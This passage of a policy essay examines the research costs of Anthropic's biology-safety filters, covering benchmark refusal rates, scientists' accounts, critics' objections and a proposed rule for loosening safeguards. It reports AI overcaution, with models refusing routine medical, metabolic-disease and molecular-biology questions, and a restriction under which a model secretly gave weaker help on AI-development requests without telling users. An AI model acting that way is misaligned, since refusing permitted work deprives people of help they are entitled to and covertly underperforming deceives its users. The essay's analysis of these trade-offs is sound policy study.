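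On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents, the safeguards intervened on about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable did alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the safeguards may not account for the whole gap. But Opus 4.8 alone passed 15.8% of all the tasks, which is consistent with users of the fallback getting roughly the older model's performance.

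The safeguards also blocked medical questions. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested the model in July, after its launch and before Anthropic revised the filter in August. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. It scored 79.7% when refusals were counted as errors, compared with 95.0% for Opus 4.8. On the questions it answered, it scored 96.6%. Most of the refused questions were not hard, since 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed or refused were answered correctly by all three other models in the study. More than 90% of the refusals were in the part of the exam covering basic science, such as physiology and pharmacology.

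Fable 5 did worst on a test that lists a patient's symptoms and asks for ten possible rare diseases. It refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, while the other models refused none and put the right disease first in 21% to 28% of cases. Many of the refused cases were inherited disorders of metabolism in children, which have no evident connection to weapons. When Okonkwo and colleagues removed the clinical framing and just asked for likely diagnoses, the model still refused 91% of the cases it had refused before.

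The study found no sign of the promised fallback, probably because the researchers connected to the model directly, where the fallback was off by default. The study also could not tell whether the biology filter had caused the refusals, but it probably had, since the launch filter blocked almost all biology. The August revision targeted questions much like these, so the rates describe only Fable 5's first weeks. Each figure also comes from a single attempt per question.

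### Accounts from working scientists

Scientists' accounts describe problems that benchmarks leave out, such as unpredictability. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 24 September 2026), Bede Constantinides writes that an earlier Claude Opus model refused test prompts about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. It also refused to explain a "k-mer", a short stretch of sequence of a fixed length. Researchers can plan around a strict but stable rule more easily than around a tool that may refuse a question it answered the day before.

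Constantinides and his colleague Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, then compared models on a question from their own field. Laboratories can look for an infection by sequencing all the DNA in a patient's sample, but most of that DNA is human. One way to remove the human DNA uses saponin, a soap-like plant compound, to break open the human cells so that an enzyme can destroy their DNA. Quick asked the models to research how saponin does this and why the method works best in very salty solutions. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered, and Quick graded its report at 75%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both open-weight models, earned 85% at their highest settings. DeepSeek's report cost $0.05, and Opus 5's cost $2.15.

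This was one question, and the person who wrote it also graded the answers, so it can't establish that open-weight models are generally as good at biology. But it shows that stronger safeguards can stop a new model from doing something its predecessor did well. Opus 5.5's message to the user explained that the model had stronger safeguards because it was more capable. The immediate loss to Constantinides and Quick was small, because a good substitute was available within minutes. They concluded that researchers in fields that Anthropic's filter flags as risky need a backup model.

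Cremieux worries about a much larger loss. If every future model had to use the filters that Fable 5 had at launch, Cremieux argues, people could not ask about their own health or undergraduate coursework, and restrictions might hold back the discovery of new treatments for decades. After the August revision, the fear about health and coursework looks exaggerated. The worry about new treatments is more convincing, because drug researchers need the dual-use subjects that the revision left blocked.

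### Costs that nobody has measured

Refusal rates measure how many requests a model blocks, but not how much research is lost. If a model refuses 76.6% of certain design tasks, the affected scientists may each lose ten minutes switching to another program, or they may abandon a project. The substitutes that Constantinides and Quick found suggest that many of the delays are short. Long automated projects are probably more likely to be disrupted, because a laboratory that has built its software around one model can't replace it quickly.

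Nobody has published a count of the researchers who switch models because of refusals. Companies could estimate it from their own records by checking how often biologists stop using their accounts after several blocked requests, although they would not know which model, if any, those biologists switched to. Switching to an open-weight model on a private computer also reduces safety, because no company can monitor its use.

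Trust is even harder to measure. LatchBio claims that refusals "reduce trust in AI tools" for biology, but its benchmark recorded only refusals, not opinions. Loss of trust could also outlast the filters that caused it. A virologist who stopped using Claude in June might not hear that the August revision had made it more useful to colleagues in the clinic, and might not apply for looser filters when they become available. Other scientists may never ask a question because they expect a refusal or fear that asking will mark their account as suspicious, and these unasked questions don't appear in any log.

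A company could measure part of the delay by recruiting laboratories that have already passed its checks, giving them looser filters in randomly chosen months, and comparing how long similar projects take under the looser and the usual filters. Twenty laboratories working for half a year would give 120 laboratory-months to compare. That would probably be too few to detect a small slowdown, but it should show whether the filters delay these scientists by minutes or weeks.

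## The objection that the argument has no stopping point

The burden on researchers would be easier to accept if it had an end date. The inequality for when an early start is worthwhile does not give an end date, and a company that has just released one model already expects a better one. Critics can conclude that safeguards will be permanent, whatever anyone learns about the models.

Nobody seems to have published the whole objection, though several critics have made parts of it. At its strongest it consists of four claims:

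1. Evidence that today's models are harmless can never count against safeguards meant for tomorrow's. If a trial shows that a model gives attackers no help, defenders can reply that the next one will. This is a reconstruction, since no named critic appears to have put it this way.
2. The cost recurs, because a more capable model is always on the way. On bede.im, Constantinides called Claude Opus 5.5 a step backwards, and Cremieux fears for decades of work on new therapies. The general claim is again a reconstruction.
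3. The company that makes the forecast also judges it, and may gain from the verdict. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, made the point about judging in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). The point about gain is a reconstruction, though Cremieux accuses Anthropic of posturing about its models' abilities and inviting regulation.
4. The same reasoning would justify almost any restriction. This is also a reconstruction, but Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, has objected to a restriction that Anthropic placed on a subject other than biology.

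### What evidence could count

A single trial of a present model does reveal little about later ones. But the preparation argument depends on a forecast, and people should trust a forecast less each time it fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defender is equally unsure between two views. On one, serious uplift has a 50% chance of arriving in any given year, and on the other it has a 5% chance. Her overall chance for the coming year is 27.5%. If three years pass without serious uplift, the probability she should give to the faster view falls from a half to

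0.5³ / (0.5³ + 0.95³) ≈ 13%

and her chance for the fourth year falls to about 11%. If she uses these figures for p in the earlier example of a company that starts a year early, the expected harm of an unprotected month has to be above 7 units at the outset and above 19 units after three quiet years. At some point she should stop, although undated forecasts like the companies' in 2025 make it hard to say when one has failed.

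Anthropic's rules also made it hard for reassuring evidence to have any effect. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold, and in 2025 it explained that the stricter safeguards applied to any model for which it had not yet made that case. By February 2026 its models were in the zone of ambiguity described earlier. A reassuring result could still have changed Anthropic's mind, but it had few quick tests left that could produce one.

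Claude Opus 4 is an example of a model with provisional safeguards under such rules. In May 2025, Anthropic left open the possibility of removing the protections, and it does not appear to have announced a verdict on the model since. In its first risk report, nine months later, Anthropic wrote that its models under ASL-3 protections "potentially do meet" the threshold for helping novices and that it was highly uncertain. According to hugobowne's notes on the system card, in *CB Threat Models*, the company judged two months after that report that a much stronger model, Mythos Preview, had probably crossed the threshold. The later models made the question about Opus 4 less urgent, and nobody outside the company could require an answer.

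Anthropic had said that the safeguards might go, but it has since committed to keeping or strengthening them. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July requires "equally or more robust measures over time" for models that can help novices make known weapons. Anthropic can still block fewer harmless requests, since a filter can become more accurate without becoming easier to defeat. It could also still decide that a particular model is below the threshold.

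An accident in 2025 and 2026 tested whether a clean record could count as evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run for 11 months on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later had another model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

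A critic could call this a year of unfiltered access without an incident. But if one person in ten million is trying to build a weapon, the figure used earlier, there is only a 0.5% chance that a group of 50,000 includes one. The result would probably have been the same whether the models were harmless or very dangerous. Anthropic similarly argues for acting preventively because rare catastrophes provide few early warnings. The absence of attacks in a group this small therefore can't justify loosening a filter, but trials that measure how much a model helps people can, because they don't depend on an attacker turning up.

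### A cost that returns with each model

A permanent burden is not in itself a reason to reject a safeguard. DNA suppliers, for example, will presumably screen orders for as long as they sell DNA. The objection is more serious if the burden on scientists grows with every model release, and whether it does depends on what happens to the older models.

Anthropic has kept its lighter safeguards on weaker models, reasoning that those models would add little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them. When Opus 5.5 refused the question about saponin, Opus 5 still answered it. Quick lost whatever improvement the new model might have offered, but he kept the access he already had. Fable 5's fallback has also changed from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5, so a scientist in a blocked field is in effect using the previous generation.

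Suppose that each generation of models cuts the time a virologist's work takes by another 5% (an invented figure). If she is always one generation behind, she loses about 5% of her time for as long as the arrangement lasts. If she can never use a model more capable than Opus 5, she loses about 5% after one generation, 10% after two and 40% after ten. A defender of the safeguards can reasonably ask her to accept the fixed lag, but the growing loss would be much harder to justify.

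Current practice seems to lead to the growing loss. Anthropic decides how heavily to guard a model mainly by what it can do, and next year's cheap model may do what an expensive one does now. The broad biology filters arrived with Fable 5 in June 2026, and by September Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's less expensive Opus line, had them too. If the company keeps the same threshold while all its models improve, every new model will eventually be heavily guarded, and only old models will be lightly guarded.

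Anthropic has also loosened some safeguards. Besides the August revision in biology, it reported that the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 produced 60% fewer false positives than before. But both changes mainly helped people whose requests were harmless and easy to recognise. Dual-use research stayed blocked, so the virologist would need vetted access to keep the loss from growing. In February 2026 Anthropic was willing to switch off the classifiers for any number of authorised users in settings with strict rules for handling highly sensitive information. Its other exemptions covered a few hundred people in total. The Life Sciences Verification Program should raise that number, and how fast it does so matters more to the objection than further changes to the public filter.

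The preparation argument stops applying to a danger once that danger arrives. Anthropic now says that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, so it can defend the filters by the harm they prevent today. The argument still applies to CB-2, Anthropic's upper threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish two biological thresholds, which limits how often the argument can start again, although a company can always add another. Anthropic added CB-2 in March 2025, less than two months before it released Opus 4.

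### Who judges the forecast

Lovely's complaint began with Anthropic's 2023 commitment to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 the company released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4 in the detail it had promised. A spokesperson told Lovely that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and rejected the idea that the company could update its commitments at any time, since the board has to approve each change. Lovely replied that Anthropic designed that process itself and judges its own compliance, with no penalty for failure beyond damage to its reputation.

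Later events mostly support him. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original duty to pause, which the February 2026 rewrite weakened. By 8 July Anthropic had issued four more versions, according to the policy's changelog. Anthropic described some of the changes as clarifications, and one increased oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission, request outside reviews.

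The narrower wording of CB-2 that Anthropic adopted in May seems to have mattered already. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models might give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. The blogger thezvi (2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help. The new wording thus made Anthropic's forecast that a model would cross CB-2 less likely to come true, even as its models improved.

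These critics fear that Anthropic will excuse itself from safeguards, while Cremieux and Constantinides think it already blocks too much. The company has commercial reasons to do either. Blocking biology requests loses customers, and setting a threshold that is hard to cross lets it avoid expensive obligations. Alarming claims might attract publicity, or rules that smaller rivals could not afford, but nobody has shown that this motivates the filters. Some of Anthropic's conduct is hard to explain as self-promotion. It disclosed the contractor failure itself, and it raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" because it had not considered those platforms. Even sincere people can misjudge their own forecasts, which is reason enough to have someone else check them.

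Outside review has worked at least once. METR examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models that automate research. Its reviewers, who had seen non-public material, concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. The review did not concern biological risk, but it shows that a reviewer with good access was willing to disagree in public.

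The arrangements for biology are weaker. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the published version leaves out important information. The Trust can ask for a review at other times, but as of August it had not, according to The Next Web. Anthropic asks outside reviewers whether its reasoning is sound and how it could reduce risk further, but not whether a safeguard blocks too much, so a virologist with that complaint has no reviewer to take it to.

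### Whether it would justify any restriction

When Anthropic introduced its first classifiers, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company was not trying to stop every misuse. "We're trying to really narrowly target the most pernicious," he said in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. About a year later, the company launched Fable 5 with nearly all of biology blocked.

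Fable 5's system card also described a restriction unrelated to microbes. The model would recognise requests aimed at developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. After an outcry that included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, the company apologised and made the restriction visible (Fortune, 2026), but kept it in place. Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought dropping this category of refusals entirely would be much better.

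Anthropic did not defend this restriction as practice for biology, so it doesn't prove that the preparation argument leads to unlimited restrictions, but it does show that a company with working filters can easily apply them to a new subject. Once the classifiers, reviewers and fallback exist, adding another restriction takes the company little effort, and users bear most of the burden.

The inequality rules out some restrictions. A ban on questions about fermenting beer would prevent almost no attacks, so x would be close to zero, and the company would learn little that helped with a dangerous model. But the inequality gives weak protection when a subject has some connection to a catastrophe, because a defender who can choose any value for x can justify almost any restriction. It would help to require that the company have no less restrictive way to get the same practice, such as the shadow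 deployments and paid testing described earlier. A company that wanted to practise blocking a whole subject would then have to explain why logging was not enough.

### Precaution has costs on both sides

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known case against relying on precaution alone. In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires regulators to act against a possible harm even when the evidence for it is uncertain. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that this principle gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including regulating. A government that is slow to approve medicines protects patients from unsafe drugs but also denies them good ones, so the principle would forbid both slow and fast approval. In his view, people think the principle favors one option because they notice some risks and overlook others.

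Biology filters fit this description closely. The epidemic that a filter might prevent is easy to imagine, while a patient whose treatment arrives late because a laboratory lost two weeks doesn't know that a filter was involved. Based on the forecasters' figures cited earlier, model safeguards and DNA screening together would reduce expected deaths by about 90 a month, if an epidemic killed 100,000 people. Delaying a hypothetical drug that would save 10,000 lives a year by two weeks would lead to about 380 deaths, more than four months' worth of that reduction. Nobody has shown that a filter has delayed a drug, and a worse epidemic would change the comparison, but a defender of filters can't assume that slowing research does no harm.

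The usual reply is that a refusal can be reversed but an epidemic cannot. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed how irreversibility affects the choice between developing a natural area now and preserving it for the time being. If development can't be undone and people will learn more about what the area is worth, preserving it has an additional value because it lets them use what they learn. This is true even if the decision-maker isn't averse to risk. They called this additional value quasi-option value.

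Publishing a model's weights is a decision of this kind. Suppose publication would give researchers 10 units of benefit a year for two years, but there is a 10% chance the model is dangerous, in which case publication does 150 units of harm. Suppose also that a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous. Publishing now is worth 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 5 units on average, which is better than never publishing. Waiting for the tests is better still. The developer loses the first year's benefit, then publishes only if the model is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 units on average. Without the tests, publishing in the second year would be worth 10 − 15 = −5 units, so the developer would not publish and waiting would be worth nothing. The quasi-option value is therefore 9 units.

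A filter is different because a company can switch it back on. Suppose the same model runs on the company's own computers and, if dangerous, does 50 units of harm in a year without the filter. Leaving the filter off for the first year is worth 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5 units. By the second year the company knows whether the model is dangerous and can set the filter accordingly, which is worth 9 units however it started. In total, the company gains 14 units if it starts without the filter and 9 if it starts with it. Because the second year is worth the same either way, the company only has to compare the first year's lost research with that year's expected harm. Starting with the filter is better if a dangerous model would do more than 100 units of harm in the first year.

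An epidemic is irreversible, which makes the harm very large, but the defender still has to estimate how likely that harm is. Sunstein pointed out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that both sides of a decision can involve irreversible losses. The money a country spends on cutting greenhouse gases is gone for good, and so is a year of a scientist's career.

Loosening a filter is partly irreversible, because a company can't take back an answer it has given. How much this matters depends on how attackers would use a model. In its February risk report, Anthropic assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out someone getting a full plan in one session. If the assumption is right, a company that restored a filter would interrupt most projects before they finished. A short, closely monitored period with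 a looser filter would then be a fairly safe experiment, much safer than publishing the weights. It would be less safe against skilled teams, who might need only a few good answers.

### A stopping rule for one model

A company could answer much of the objection by committing in advance to conditions for loosening a safeguard. Claude Opus 5.5 is a good example because Anthropic gave it broader biology filters than Opus 5. The rule below covers only the broad layer that blocks dual-use research. The narrower filter against requests for weapons would stay. The dates and figures are illustrative.

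1. On 22 March 2027, six months after the release, Anthropic publishes a decision to keep, loosen or tighten the broad filter, with reasons. If it publishes nothing, verified scientists get the filter that Opus 5 had.
2. Anthropic loosens the filter if any one of three conditions holds. Skilled teams using Opus 5.5 without filters finish a set of design tasks less than 10% faster than equally good teams using Opus 5. An open-weight model has matched Opus 5.5 on the same biology tests for three months. Or a narrower classifier, running in the background, catches at least 95% of the dangerous requests that the broad one catches and makes half as many mistakes. If the teams using Opus 5.5 finish more than twice as fast, the filter stays, and Anthropic looks for further weaknesses in it.
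3. Every month, independent biologists examine 1,000 randomly chosen requests from scientists who have agreed to take part. Anthropic publishes the share of harmless requests that its filter blocked. If the share exceeds 5% for two months running, it has to retrain the classifier.
4. An outside body with access to the unfiltered model and the sampled requests rules on whether the conditions have been met. It can find the filter too strict as well as too loose, and Anthropic can't choose or dismiss it alone.

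A sample of 1,000 is large enough for this purpose. If the true rate of mistaken blocks is 5%, the measured rate will usually fall between about 3.6% and 6.4%. Requiring two bad months in a row reduces the chance that Anthropic has to retrain a good classifier because of an unlucky sample.

The condition about open-weight models is the most contentious. If these models trail by about four months, Opus 5.5 could meet it by the spring of 2027, and the least careful developer would in effect decide how long everyone else's filters last. thezvi similarly criticises Anthropic's current policy for no longer ruling out the release of a potentially unsafe model if a competitor releases one first. The condition is easier to defend for a filter that blocks scientists, because once an attacker can get equally good help elsewhere, the filter mostly burdens the scientists. Tests of whether the condition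 is met would have to cover the relevant biology, since a general benchmark could hide a large gap there.

A defender might also object to the automatic lapse, because a company could loosen a safeguard just by missing a deadline. Limiting the lapse to verified scientists reduces that danger, and Anthropic could avoid it altogether by publishing its reasons on time.

Companies have adopted pieces of this rule, but no company appears to have adopted all of it for any model.

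| Part of the rule | Nearest existing practice | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months | A date on which it must justify a particular filter again |
| Evidence for loosening | Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove Opus 4's protections if the model proved to be below the threshold | A test, a deadline and an announced result |
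| Published false-positive rate | Anthropic reported an 85% cut in biology fallbacks in August 2026 | A regular figure for mistaken blocks, which its policy does not require |
| Outside judge | METR (2026) reviewed one section of a risk report, and SecureBio tests OpenAI's models before release | Authority over the decision, and a duty to look for over-blocking |

OpenAI's escape clause about less careful competitors is a partial version of the condition about open-weight models, but OpenAI has not said it would use the clause to give biologists more access.

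The review date would be the easiest part for Anthropic to add. About once a year, it commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the main procedures in its scaling policy. That reviewer does not judge whether the safeguards are right, but it could easily check whether the company had published a decision on Opus 5.5 by 22 March.
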